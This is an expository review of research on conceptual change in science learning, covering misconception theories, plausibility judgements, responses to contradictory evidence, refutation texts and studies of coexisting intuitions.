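Chi considers learners whose ideas conflict with the lesson, and she distinguishes cases by how much has to change. In the simplest case, the learner has a single false belief, such as that the heart puts oxygen into the blood. A text that states and contradicts this belief is often enough to correct it.

A flawed mental model is harder to correct because its parts are consistent with one another. Many students think blood travels from the heart to the body and back in a single loop, when it actually makes two loops, one of them through the lungs. A student with the single-loop model can answer many questions coherently and fit new facts into it without noticing a problem. Chi thinks correcting enough individual beliefs can still transform the model, especially if other beliefs depend on them.

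In Chi's view, the most stubborn errors come from assigning a concept to the wrong category. Carey lists a common example, the idea that a light bulb uses up electric current. Current is a process, a flow of charge around the whole circuit, and as much of it leaves the bulb as enters. Students who think the bulb uses it up are treating it as a substance, like fuel. If a teacher corrects only that belief, they will go on to infer other false ones, such as that a battery is a container full of current. Because students may never have met the right category, Chi recommends teaching what this kind of process is like before telling them that current is one.

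In the framework theory, Vosniadou and Brewer similarly suggest that children first think of the Earth as an ordinary physical object, which needs something to hold it up, and only later as an astronomical one. Chi's account makes the stronger prediction that errors will occur in groups, in which students give a concept the properties of the wrong category. Students' wording is ambiguous evidence for this, because physicists also talk about heat flowing and batteries storing energy without making the mistake. A researcher would have to show that students also draw the wrong inferences.

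### Small intuitions with no theory behind them

diSessa doubts that there is usually anything so large behind a wrong answer. On his account, known as knowledge in pieces, people have a great many small intuitions that they have picked up from common events and do not feel any need to justify. He calls them phenomenological primitives. Wittmann gives the example of "closer means stronger", which is true of the heat from a fire but gives the wrong explanation of summer. Another is "dying away", which fits both the ring of a bell and a box that slides to a stop after a hard push.

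Wittmann uses such intuitions to explain how students reason about the tossed coin. They know that a throw makes things move and that effects die away, which together give them an explanation of why the coin slows down as it rises. They can reason this way without a theory of stored force, and a different problem might call up different intuitions in the same student. In Wittmann's research, students often treated a pulse travelling along a string like a thrown object. They expected a harder flick of the hand to make it go faster, as a harder throw would with a ball, and some thought that two pulses would bounce off each other when they met, as balls would.

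If this is right, students have no theory to replace, and contradicting their intuitions is the wrong way to teach them. The intuition that a fire feels hotter from close by, for example, is correct, and they should keep it. Learning consists largely of changing which intuitions come to mind in which situations, so the old ones should survive even in adults who know the science. The account would also explain why Kelly changed her explanation of the seasons after the interviewer asked her to mark where she would be on her own drawing.

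diSessa and Sherin go on to ask what a scientific concept is, if it is built from such pieces. Their answer for some concepts is a "coordination class", which combines ways of picking out the relevant information in a situation with a network of ideas about what follows from it. Wittmann illustrates both parts with a driver who sees something small and orange drifting down in front of the car, takes it for a leaf and doesn't swerve, but who would swerve for something small, grey and fast. To have the concept of force in this sense, a student has to pick out forces correctly in many different situations. The student may manage it for a pushed box and fail for a tossed coin, so asking whether they "have" the concept may have no simple answer.

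One objection is that a researcher with enough small intuitions to choose from can explain any answer after hearing it. diSessa replies that his proposals are more explicit than most in the field, and that they have held up against detailed records of students' reasoning as it unfolds. The objection still applies when researchers do not say in advance which situations should trigger which intuitions.

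### The competing studies of force

Interviews about force sharpened the disagreement. In "The changing meanings of force" (2002), Ioannides and Vosniadou asked Greek children, from kindergarten age to about fifteen, about objects that were standing still, moving or being pushed. They concluded that most children used the word "force" in one of a few consistent ways. Many of the youngest thought force was something inside big or heavy objects. Many older children thought that objects acquire force when something sets them moving, which is the idea behind the extra arrow on the coin.

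diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, repeated the study in a closely similar form with American students and did not find the same consistency. They then added new situations. Students paid attention to features that Ioannides and Vosniadou had not considered, and changed their answers systematically when those features changed. Even students who seemed to share one meaning of force reasoned differently about the new situations.

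diSessa and colleagues also argue that "coherence" and "fragmentation" are not well defined, and a little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Imagine a child who answers in line with a particular model 90 per cent of the time, with each answer independent of the others. The chance of a perfect record is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, over five questions, but only 12 per cent over twenty. If the coders allow one slip in twenty, it rises to 39 per cent. The same child could easily count as coherent in one study and fragmented in another.

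Supporters of coherence have two replies. First, Carey argued well before these studies that a theory has to be consistent only about the phenomena it is meant to explain, and that questions about cases at its edges can confuse followers of any historical theory. This is fair, but the researcher then has to say beforehand which cases are central, or no inconsistency could count against the theory. Second, Vosniadou and Brewer expect schooling to produce some inconsistency, as children try and fail to reconcile their own model with the taught one. In the day and night interviews, two of the first-graders gave mixed explanations, compared with seven in each of the older groups. diSessa could answer that children who collect ideas piecemeal would show the same pattern.

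Some findings are consistent with both views. Carey describes Laurence Viennot's finding that students use "force" for two different things. One is an interaction that depends on where an object is and roughly follows Newton's laws. The other is a supply of force that keeps an object moving. Students use this second idea when a problem makes the motion obvious, particularly if the object is moving against the real force. Carey takes this as evidence of a single concept that has not yet split into two, but it could equally be evidence that the situation determines which idea a student uses.

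*Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark et al., 2014) reports that results varied substantially across an international series of these force studies. Earlier studies in the series had found differences between every city and country, but two Turkish cities gave similar results. Language may explain some of the variation. The ordinary Greek word for force, *dynami*, also means strength or power, so Greek speakers can naturally say that a big stone has a lot of it. The general claim that children hold one consistent theory of force now looks too strong. The opposite extreme, that any intuition might appear anywhere, fits badly with the children who thought the Earth was flat and never explained night by its turning.

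In any learner, the framework theory suggests looking for blended answers that combine the new information with an old assumption. Chi's account suggests looking for groups of errors that all follow from treating something as the wrong kind of thing, where correcting one error leaves the others in place. To test for knowledge in pieces, one would ask the same question in several wordings and settings and see whether the answer changes.

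## Plausibility: definitions, models and rating studies

People who think summer happens because the Earth is closer to the Sun may have a theory, or only an intuition that things are hotter closer to a fire. Either way, they have no reason to adopt the explanation that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons until they judge that it might be true. Researchers call this a plausibility judgement, but disagree about what goes into it and how to measure it.

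### What the word means

In *Plausibility Judgments in Conceptual Change and Epistemic Cognition*, Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016) define plausibility as a person's judgement of an explanation's potential truthfulness. They build on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who wrote that finding a claim plausible "falls far short of outright commitment". For example, people may find it plausible that wastewater from fracking has increased the number of earthquakes in Oklahoma, but not commit to that explanation because natural movements of the Earth's crust could also explain the increase.

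This makes plausibility different from probability. Someone who has just heard the tilt explanation of the seasons may find it plausible and still find the distance explanation plausible, without being confused. But if at most one explanation gives the main cause, the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Anyone who gives the tilt explanation a probability of 0.8 can give the distance explanation at most 0.2.

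Plausibility is also ordinal, unlike probability. A probability of 0.8 is four times as high as one of 0.2, but a plausibility rating of 8 out of 10 means only that an explanation is more plausible than one rated 2.

Welch (2017), in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*, traces the idea that opposites can both be plausible to a legal puzzle that Plato and Aristotle both discuss. In one version, a strong man is accused of assault. It is plausible that he did it, because he was strong enough, and plausible that he did not, because he would have known that everyone would suspect him. Welch finds a family of related concepts of plausibility in the literature rather than a single one, including several mathematical measures in logic.

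Lombardi and colleagues distinguish plausibility from four notions that are easily confused with it, including coherence and comprehensibility. A story in which a giant pulls the Sun closer every June is coherent, but few adults would find it plausible. Posner and colleagues' 1982 definition of plausibility, the expected fit between a new idea and what a person already thinks, is closer to coherence. Someone can also understand every step of the argument that humans are changing the climate and still find it implausible, perhaps because they think people can only affect their local surroundings.

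Credibility is mainly a property of an explanation's source and depends on the source's expertise and honesty. A trusted teacher can make the tilt explanation more plausible, but so can the content of the lesson.

Finally, belief differs from plausibility in that it involves commitment. Lombardi and colleagues give the example of people who believe that summer is when the Earth is nearest the Sun, and who find the scientific account hard to believe. The contrast works best for firm beliefs like this one. Someone who is 50 per cent confident in each of two explanations isn't committed to either, and the main difference from plausibility is then that the two degrees of confidence can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

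### Rescher's rules for choosing between claims

Rescher's 1976 book *Plausible Reasoning* sets out a method for deciding what to accept when information from different sources conflicts.

The reasoner first rates each claim by the reliability of its source, which can be a person, memory, the senses or a principle such as a preference for simple explanations. A claim with several sources normally gets the rating of the most reliable one. In Welch's example, a claim supported by sources with reliabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 gets a plausibility of 0.7. The reasoner then compares the claims with their rivals and discards some until the rest are consistent. Rescher's cardinal rule for this step is "never make the more plausible give way to what is less so". Surviving this step raises a claim's standing, so the reasoner can then reappraise the original ratings and even the standards behind them.

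Plausible reasoning starts with too many candidates for truth, some of which contradict each other, and narrows them down to the most defensible position. Rescher (1992), in *Response*, contrasts this method with reasoning outwards from a few secure truths.

Suppose someone gives the distance explanation a plausibility of 0.6 and takes it to imply that the whole Earth has summer at the same time. A friend who grew up in Sydney, whose reliability they rate at 0.9, tells them that July is winter there. The two claims conflict, so they should reject the distance explanation. If they had heard the same thing from a cousin who likes making things up, and whom they rate at 0.3, the rule would require them to keep the distance explanation and reject a true report. By Rescher's standards, a person can reasonably keep a mistaken idea as long as they are willing to reconsider how much they trust the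 source that contradicts it.

Another of Rescher's rules deals with what follows from plausible claims. As Walton (1992), in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, explains, the conclusion of a valid argument from consistent premises must be at least as plausible as the least plausible premise. The claim "A and B" implies A and also implies B, so it can't be more plausible than either. But A and B taken together imply "A and B", so it can't be less plausible than the weaker of the two. Therefore

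plaus(A and B) = the smaller of plaus(A) and plaus(B).

Under Rescher's rule, ten claims that each have a plausibility of 0.8 have a joint plausibility of 0.8, so an explanation does not become less plausible by having many parts. By contrast, if ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.8, the chance that all ten are true is only 11 per cent.

Walton objects that there may be good evidence that Jones is less than five feet tall, and good evidence that Jones is an All-Star forward for the Los Angeles Lakers, but it is not plausible that both are true. Rescher replies that we have to judge each claim against all the evidence, and that if both were still highly plausible, their combination would be too. This is a good answer to the basketball case, but it doesn't help with Walton's other example, two tosses of a coin. The first toss tells us nothing about the second, yet two heads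 are less likely than one. Rescher could insist that plausibility isn't meant to track likelihood, but then anyone deciding what to expect would do better to use probability.

Rescher's way of combining sources is also questionable. If a claim normally takes the rating of its best source, five independent witnesses each rated 0.7 make it no more plausible than one would. Most people would find five witnesses more convincing.

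### Falling bottles and growling hounds

The psychologists Louise Connell and Mark Keane give more weight to support from several sources. Connell and Keane (2004) asked 40 students in Dublin to rate pairs of sentences from 0 (not at all plausible) to 10 (highly plausible). The first sentence in each pair described an everyday event, such as a bottle falling off a shelf. The second described a result of that event (the bottle smashed), a property of the object (it was pretty), something else that might happen anyway (it sparkled) or something with no obvious connection (it melted). The average ratings for these four types were 7.8, 5.5, 4.2 and 2.0. Four independent judges later sorted the 96 pairs by type. The ratings followed the same order for the 72 pairs on which the judges largely agreed with the original classification.

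In a second experiment, Connell and Keane tested whether the ratings depended on how often words occur together in ordinary texts. After "The pack saw the fox", for example, "The hounds growled" means much the same as "The hounds snarled", but "growled" has a closer statistical link to the words in the first sentence. The 23 people whose ratings they analysed gave an average of 7.1 to the pairs with stronger links and 7.3 to those with weaker links, which was not a reliable difference. Familiar wording therefore doesn't seem to explain the ratings.

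Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, propose that a scenario is plausible when it fits a person's prior knowledge with plenty of corroboration, little complexity and little conjecture. To test this, they wrote a computer program that stores common-sense conditions for events. For example, an animal may growl because it is in pain or hunting something.

Given the sentences about the fox and the hounds, the program searches for chains of conditions that would make the second sentence true. In one chain, dogs are predators and foxes are prey, so the hounds are hunting the fox and growl at it. In another, the hounds growl at a creature the sentences do not mention. The program uses the number of chains as a measure of corroboration and their average length as a measure of complexity. It also counts the chains that rely only on things the sentences mention, because the others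 involve conjecture.

The program turns these numbers into a rating between 0 and 10. Each extra chain raises the rating by less than the one before, so even very well-supported scenarios never pass 10. Four chains with an average of three conditions each, none of them conjectural, produce a rating of 7.1. Three such chains produce 6.5, and if one of the three is conjectural the rating falls to 6.1. These are the results for four scenarios that begin "The waitress dropped the cup":

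| Second sentence | Chains | Average length | Chains without conjecture | Program's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup smashed. | 11 | 3.6 | 2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| The cup was delicate. | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| The cup glistened. | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| The cup floated. | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Over 60 sentence pairs, the correlation between the program's ratings and people's average ratings was 0.78, so the program accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Connell and Keane wrote the program's store of knowledge without consulting the test sentences. The order of the four types stayed the same when they varied each ingredient's weight from about half to one and a half times its normal value. The fit is good, but part of it must come from the wide gap in ratings between smashing and melting, which any program that could detect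 a missing connection would reproduce.

The model was designed for simple events, but it may help explain why the distance explanation of the seasons comes so easily. Everyday experience with stoves and campfires corroborates the explanation, which takes a single step and involves nothing unfamiliar. The tilt explanation needs several steps, and most people have no everyday experience of a tilted planet.

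Plausibility in this sense is also easy to manipulate. In two further experiments, Connell (2004, *Making the Implausible Plausible*) encouraged people to connect the events in a normally implausible scenario, which made them find it more plausible. A teacher could use this technique to prepare students for the tilt explanation, but it would work equally well for a false explanation.

These ratings may not measure potential truth. Nobody has reason to doubt that a falling bottle was pretty, yet the students rated such pairs more than two points lower than pairs in which something smashed. They seem to have judged how well the second sentence followed from the first. Lombardi and colleagues also observe that Connell and Keane's definition is closer to coherence than their own.

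### Automatic judgements, emotions and motives

In their 2016 article, Lombardi and colleagues combine Rescher's cycle with Connell and Keane's three ingredients. They argue that both earlier models are too "cold", in Pintrich and colleagues' sense, because they leave out emotions and motives. They also think Rescher describes judging plausibility as deliberate, when people often do it automatically.

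Much of their evidence for automatic judgement comes from studies of reading, including several by Tobias Richter and his colleagues. People read implausible sentences more slowly. Schroeder, Richter and Hoever found that readers judged statements more plausible when these fitted easily into the picture of the situation they had built from the text. In a later study by Maier and Richter, this tendency was weaker among readers whose goal encouraged them to think harder about the text. Slow reading shows only that a reader had difficulty with a sentence, and the reader may not have considered whether it was true. Maier and Richter's study is more informative because it suggests that deliberate thought can change an automatic judgement.

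Lombardi and colleagues illustrate their model with an imaginary pupil, Keisha, who has read online that the Sun is causing climate change. Her teacher now tells her that humans are causing it. In the model, five things affect a person's first impression of a new explanation:

- how well it fits what the person already knows;
- how complicated it is;
- how much of it seems to be conjecture;
- how credible its source is;
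- mental shortcuts and biases, such as giving too much weight to recent events.

Keisha trusts her teacher, which counts in favour of the new explanation. But the subject is complicated, she has heard that scientists are uncertain about it, and there has just been an unusual spring blizzard. The teacher shows the class a graph of rising temperatures, which reminds her of a film that her father dismissed as politics. She gets angry and stops thinking about the explanation. She finds it less plausible than what she read online, so the model predicts no conceptual change.

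The next day, the class compares the two explanations with the evidence. Keisha learns that over the past 30 years the energy coming from the Sun has fallen while temperatures have risen. She becomes curious and deliberately reconsiders her earlier judgement, a step Lombardi and colleagues call plausibility reappraisal. The potential for conceptual change is weak if the human explanation now seems about as plausible as the solar one, and strong if it seems more plausible. In the model, automatic and deliberate judgement are the two ends of a continuum. Where someone falls on it depends on their motives, their interest in the topic, their feelings about it, and whether they enjoy thinking about difficult questions.

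The evidence on emotions comes mainly from a survey of teachers by Lombardi and Sinatra. Teachers who felt angrier about teaching climate change, or who had a stronger desire for definite answers, rated human-caused climate change as less plausible. Anger may have stopped the angrier teachers from considering the science. It is just as possible that teachers who already found the science implausible were angry about having to teach it, and Lombardi and colleagues accept that the direction of causation is uncertain.

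The model is also hard to refute. People can find a new explanation more plausible than the old one and still not change their conception, because other factors, such as loyalty to a group or a personal stake in the old idea, may override that judgement. Unless researchers measure these factors beforehand, they can use them afterwards to explain almost any failed prediction. The model's clearest prediction is that people will not change their conception while the old explanation still seems more plausible.

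### The climate change lessons

Lombardi and Sinatra had earlier followed 83 undergraduates for a semester. Those who found human-caused climate change more plausible learned more about the difference between weather and climate, even after allowing for what they already knew. The students' plausibility ratings did not change significantly, although one of the courses was entirely about climate. Lombardi and Sinatra suspected this was because nobody had asked the students to weigh the scientific explanation against an alternative.

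In *Plausibility reappraisals and shifts in middle school students' climate change conceptions*, Lombardi, Sinatra and Nussbaum (2013) tested this idea with seventh-graders at a school in the southwestern United States. They randomly assigned half of 14 science classes to a critical evaluation task and the other half to a unit from the normal curriculum. Each activity took two 45-minute lessons. The main analysis covers 169 students, 86 of whom did the evaluation task.

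Before the lessons, all students read a definition of plausibility and a short description of two explanations of current climate change. One was that human activities are releasing more greenhouse gases, and the other was that the Sun is giving out more energy. The students rated each explanation from 1 ("greatly implausible or even impossible") to 10 ("highly plausible"). They also completed a questionnaire about how far climate scientists would agree with various statements, which measured whether students knew the scientific view, not whether they accepted it.

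The evaluation classes first discussed how scientists change their plausibility judgements, and learned that contradictory evidence usually has the most influence. They then read four pages of evidence and drew arrows from each piece to both explanations, showing whether the evidence supported, strongly supported, contradicted or had nothing to do with each one. Afterwards they explained some of their arrows in writing. The other classes read the same four pages but used them to predict the future climate, without comparing the explanations.

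Lombardi and colleagues subtracted each student's rating of the solar explanation from their rating of the human one. In the evaluation classes, the average difference rose from −0.3 to 1.6, so the students went from slightly favouring the solar explanation to favouring the human one. In the other classes it barely changed, from 0.0 to −0.2.

Knowledge scores rose from 92.3 to 95.5 in the evaluation classes and fell from 91.5 to 90.7 in the others. The article describes a questionnaire of 27 statements, which would give a maximum score of 135, but reports a maximum of 170. The gain is therefore easier to judge against the spread of scores. It was a little over a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but respectable for 90 minutes of teaching.

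The results for individual statements were more mixed. Students in the evaluation classes became more likely to say that scientists blame humans for current climate change (the average rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5). They did not become significantly less likely to say that scientists blame an increase in the Sun's energy, even though the evidence was supposed to count against this explanation. Some students may have added the new explanation without giving up the old one.

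Six months later, three of the four teachers gave 96 students the knowledge questionnaire again. Students from the evaluation classes had kept their gain, averaging 89.9 before the lessons, 92.8 just after them and 92.6 six months later. The other students averaged 88.7, 88.2 and 88.0. However, the two groups' changes across the three occasions did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.074), so the evidence for a lasting advantage is weaker than the averages suggest. Nobody measured plausibility again, so it is unknown whether the students still found the human explanation more plausible.

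The study is good evidence that a short exercise in weighing rival explanations can change both plausibility ratings and knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the first change caused the second. The students reported both after the same lessons, and thinking carefully about the evidence could have improved each separately. The evaluation classes had also just heard how scientists change their plausibility judgements, so some students may have altered their ratings because they thought this was the point of the lesson. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to change students' plausibility judgements without teaching the relevant facts, then see whether the students learn more from a later lesson.

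The choice of task may also matter a great deal. In a pilot study that used six pieces of evidence instead of four, Lombardi and colleagues found no significant effect, probably because the students had too much to keep track of.

A 2014 study by Lombardi, Seyranian and Sinatra examined an earlier step in the model, how a source affects plausibility judgements. People rated claims about climate change as more plausible when they trusted the author, and their ratings also depended on how certain the claims seemed. These results support two of the five influences in the model, but the study did not test whether reappraisal leads to learning. In 2016, Lombardi and colleagues wrote that the model still needed testing and that it was speculative to claim that repeated reappraisal teaches students to think more scientifically.

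### What people mean when they rate plausibility

The most serious problem with all these ratings is that people may not use the word "plausible" as the researchers do. Lombardi and colleagues admit in a footnote to the 2016 article that people in their studies may have confused plausibility with probability or belief, and had little opportunity to reflect on the difference. They recommend interviews in which people think aloud while rating, to find out what the raters have in mind.

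The ratings offer some evidence that people distinguish plausibility from probability and belief. People often rated both explanations of climate change as highly plausible, which they should not do if they are judging probability or committing themselves to a belief. This evidence would be more convincing if the two explanations excluded each other. A student might reasonably think that humans and the Sun are both warming the planet, and so consider both claims highly probable too. The tilt and distance explanations of the seasons would make a better test, as long as the question asked for the main cause.

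Averaging the differences between ratings also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. If plausibility only ranks explanations, as Lombardi and colleagues maintain, the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Counting how many students ranked the human explanation higher before and after the lessons would avoid this assumption.

The definition has also changed. In 2013, plausibility was a judgement of how potentially true new information is compared with what a person already thinks. The 2016 definition dropped the comparison. Someone who has just given up the distance explanation could therefore find the tilt explanation more plausible by the 2013 definition but no more plausible by the 2016 one.

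A researcher could check for some confusion between plausibility and probability by asking people to rate the tilt and distance explanations separately, then divide 100 points between them according to how likely each is to be the main cause. Someone who rates them 8 and 7 but splits the points 90 to 10 is treating plausibility and probability differently. If most people's ratings mirrored their points, the plausibility scale would be measuring probability.

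## Controlled experiments on people who meet contradictory evidence

People may hold on to an old explanation when an experiment contradicts it, even if they find the new one plausible. In one study, a teacher dropped two blocks of different weights from the same height to show pupils that heavy objects do not fall faster than light ones. The blocks seemed to hit the ground together. Two pupils decided that the blocks had fallen at different speeds but the difference was too small to see over a metre or so. Others said that the blocks must weigh the same.

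In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) collected this and many similar cases from classrooms, psychology experiments and the history of science. They concluded that people respond to contradictory findings in seven ways, only one of which is to change their theory.

### Seven responses to a contradictory finding

Each response is a different combination of answers to three questions: whether the person accepts the finding, whether they can explain it (or why they reject it), and whether they change their theory.

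| Response | Example | Accepts it? | Explains it? | Changes theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | A girl who thinks mustard causes colds overlooks the cases in which people ate mustard and stayed well | No | No | No |
| Rejecting | Meters show the same current on both sides of a light bulb, and pupils who expected less on one side say the equipment is broken | No | Yes | No |
| Excluding | Children who think all blocks balance in the middle decide that blocks with a hidden weight are impossible to balance, and stop worrying about them | Not necessarily | No | No |
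| Holding in abeyance | A student who doubts quantum mechanics answers a question about it with "I'll tell you in 20 years" | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Reinterpreting | A six-year-old expects one side of a balance to drop, sees both stay level, and says the weights are too light | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making a peripheral change | A child hears that the Earth is round and decides that it is a flat disc | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
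| Changing theory | A pupil stops thinking that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces, and says that its volume does | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chinn and Brewer argue that other combinations are psychologically implausible. For example, someone who thinks a finding is false has no reason to change their theory because of it. The boundary between the last two responses depends on what counts as the core of a theory. The child who thinks the Earth is a disc has learned something about its shape, but Chinn and Brewer call the change peripheral because the child still thinks the ground is flat. Many of the blended models that Vosniadou and Brewer found would also count as peripheral changes.

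Some of the studies behind the list also roughly indicate how often people protect their theories. Pickering and Monts studied undergraduates whose own measurements in a chemistry laboratory were correct but contradicted what they believed. Forty-five per cent said the measurements were wrong, and almost half of these students gave a vague reason or none. Lawson and Worsnop followed school classes, in which more than half the students were creationists, through three weeks of lessons on evolution. The share who agreed that fossils were "intentionally put on the Earth to confuse humans" rose from 1 to 7 per cent. Chinn and Brewer suggest that some students adopted this idea to protect their belief in creation from the fossil evidence.

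Rejecting a finding can be sensible. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that a scientist who dismissed every claim of a great new discovery would be right 95 per cent of the time. A pupil who distrusts a school ammeter isn't obviously reasoning badly, and Bayesian models of belief can specify when that distrust is reasonable.

Chinn and Brewer chose their examples to illustrate the seven categories, so the examples can't show that the list is complete. *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) tested the list on undergraduates. The results generally supported it, but Chinn and Brewer had to add an eighth response, being unsure whether the data are valid. The original list omitted this because it assumed that people always decide, at least implicitly, whether to believe a finding.

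To explain why people respond in the ways listed, Chinn and Brewer point to a person's prior knowledge, the alternative theories available, the data, and how the person evaluates the data. Prior knowledge matters partly because some beliefs are entrenched, meaning that a lot of evidence supports them and they help explain many different things. Researchers could measure both properties before a lesson, which would avoid the circularity in Posner and colleagues' explanation of why CP defended absolute time.

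### Contradiction on its own

Contradictory evidence often fails to change people's minds. Rowell and Dawson worked with 12 learners who thought that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces, and three switched to volume after seeing evidence for it. Burbules and Linn used contradictory evidence on the same topic and convinced more than 70 per cent of a group of adolescents in a single session. Their teaching method may explain the higher rate, but so may differences between the two groups of learners.

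Seeing an anomaly repeatedly seems to help. In *Anomalies as a catalyst for middle school students knowledge* (2003), pupils crossed fruit flies in a computer simulation and found unexpected patterns of inheritance. Their explanations of these patterns improved, but unevenly. They proposed more hypotheses about the anomaly that appeared more often, and were more likely to run the test that produced it. A single striking demonstration, like the two falling blocks, gives pupils much less to explain and makes it easier to blame the equipment.

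### Refutation texts

A refutation text states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct idea. A text about the seasons might say that many people think summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun, that this is false because the Earth is nearest in January, and that the real cause is the tilt of its axis. Researchers usually compare such a text with one that explains the tilt without mentioning the misconception. Both groups of readers learn something that conflicts with the misconception, so the comparison measures the benefit of pointing out the conflict.

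*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with a total of 10,265 participants. After reading, people given a refutation text scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on correct beliefs than people given another text, and 0.38 lower on incorrect beliefs. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.37 puts the average reader of a refutation text ahead of about 64 per cent of the people given the other text. The advantage was almost the same (0.36) when Danielson and colleagues compared how much each group had improved. They found little sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Schroeder and Kucera (2022) also found a moderate benefit in a meta-analysis of 33 studies.

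The effect varies a lot around this average. Danielson and colleagues' 95 per cent prediction interval for the effect on correct beliefs in a new study runs from −0.53 to 1.26, so some refutation texts may well do worse than ordinary ones. None of the 26 features they examined explained the variation, including the topic, the readers' level of education and the delay before the test. They take this as evidence that refutation texts work in a wide range of circumstances. But if the effect really varies this much, something must cause the variation, and teachers don't yet know what to look for when choosing a text.

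Refutation texts seem to change beliefs more than feelings. The average effects on attitudes (0.08), positive emotions and negative emotions did not differ reliably from zero. Each average comes from only seven studies, so moderate effects could have gone undetected. Some researchers had worried that repeating a misconception might strengthen it, or that people might defend it more firmly when a correction threatened their values. According to Danielson and colleagues, later evidence suggests that these backfire effects are rare and small.

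It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Danielson and colleagues cite Lombardi, Sinatra and Nussbaum's climate lessons as evidence that refutation texts can still have an advantage after six months, but those lessons tested the effect of comparing rival explanations, not refutation.

These studies also mostly measure belief revision. In an example from Danielson and colleagues, someone who learns that COVID-19 vaccines do not cause infertility can give up the original claim without changing how they think about viruses or fertility, if they regard the claim as an isolated fact. By contrast, a text that corrects someone's idea of how greenhouse gases warm the planet may change their understanding of a whole subject. Danielson and colleagues note that most researchers expect changing deeply rooted concepts to require longer and more interactive teaching than a single text can provide.

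### Why an explanation helps

Panayiota Kendeou and her colleagues explain the effect of refutation texts with the Knowledge Revision Components framework. In this framework, anything that enters long-term memory stays there, and reading about a subject can reactivate it. A refutation text puts the misconception and the correct idea close together, so that both are active in the reader's mind at once. The reader can then notice that they conflict and connect the correct idea to the misconception. From then on the two ideas compete. The correct idea is more likely to win if the text has given it many causal links to other things the reader knows, because each link is another way for a later question to bring it to mind.

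The framework implies that "the Earth's distance from the Sun doesn't cause summer" should work less well alone than when followed by an explanation of the Earth's tilt. It also suggests another explanation for the pooled results: refutation texts may help because they are more coherent, whether or not they deny anything. Danielson and colleagues measured each text's coherence with a computer program and found that differences in coherence between the two texts in a study did not predict the size of the effect. This is only weak evidence against the coherence explanation, since the program's measure of causal coherence depends on connecting words such as "because", and a text can contain many of these and still explain very little.

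Research on retracted information provides a more direct test. In experiments by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, but many still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions such as why there was so much smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson. The readers had believed the first message for only a few minutes, so the effect can't depend on a theory held since childhood. They seem to have kept using the paint and gas because the correction left them with no other explanation for the smoke.

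Teachers can also begin with something the learner already gets right. John Clement (1993) did this with students who did not believe that a table pushes up on a book lying on it. Most students accept that a spring pushes back against a hand, so the teacher starts there and moves through intermediate cases called bridging analogies, such as a book on a foam pad and then on a thin, flexible board. By the end, students can think of the table as a very stiff spring. On three topics in mechanics, classes taught this way gained much more than comparison classes. The lessons also included much discussion, so the analogies may not account for all of the difference.

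Bridging analogies fit diSessa's view that students have many useful intuitions and need to learn when each one applies. Here the teacher extends a correct intuition about springs to tables, without having to refute a theory. Analogies may also help in texts. *Roles of Grain Size and Emotions in Conceptual Change*, an April 2026 conference paper, compares climate texts that include an added analogy, an added refutation or both, and reports improvements from all three.

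### Timed judgements of scientific statements

If Kendeou and her colleagues are right that nothing leaves long-term memory, people who learn the correct explanation of the seasons should still have the distance explanation in memory. Coexistence means that an old concept survives alongside the new one meant to replace it. People who know the science seldom volunteer their old ideas, so psychologists have looked for signs of them in how quickly people answer questions.

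In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 undergraduates to judge whether 200 statements were true or false, as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. In half the statements, everyday intuition and science agree. "The moon revolves around the Earth" is true on both views, and "The sun revolves around the moon" is false on both. In the other half they disagree, as in "The Earth revolves around the sun". The two kinds of statement were about equally long on average and used the same relations, such as one thing revolving around another.

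If scientific ideas have replaced the students' earlier ones, students should have only one answer to each statement, and statements that contradict intuition should take no longer to judge than the others. But if the earlier ideas are still there, a statement like "The Earth revolves around the sun" will bring two conflicting answers to mind, and students will need time to suppress the wrong one and will sometimes fail.

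| Subject | Usual age of conceptual change | Correct when science and intuition agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | Under 10 | 90% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Germs | Under 10 | 90% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Inheritance | Under 10 | 78% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Matter | Under 10 | 90% | 61% | 0.40 |
| Physiology | Under 10 | 94% | 71% | 0.52 |
| Astronomy | 10 or over, if ever | 83% | 66% | 0.24 |
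| Evolution | 10 or over, if ever | 72% | 47% | 0.17 |
| Mechanics | 10 or over, if ever | 78% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Heat | 10 or over, if ever | 85% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Waves | 10 or over, if ever | 81% | 59% | 0.37 |

Students were less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects, and took about a third of a second longer on average. The delay was statistically reliable in eight subjects. The full version of the study, published in 2012, had 150 participants, according to *Scientific American*, and found signs of conflict for 86 per cent of its 50 concepts.

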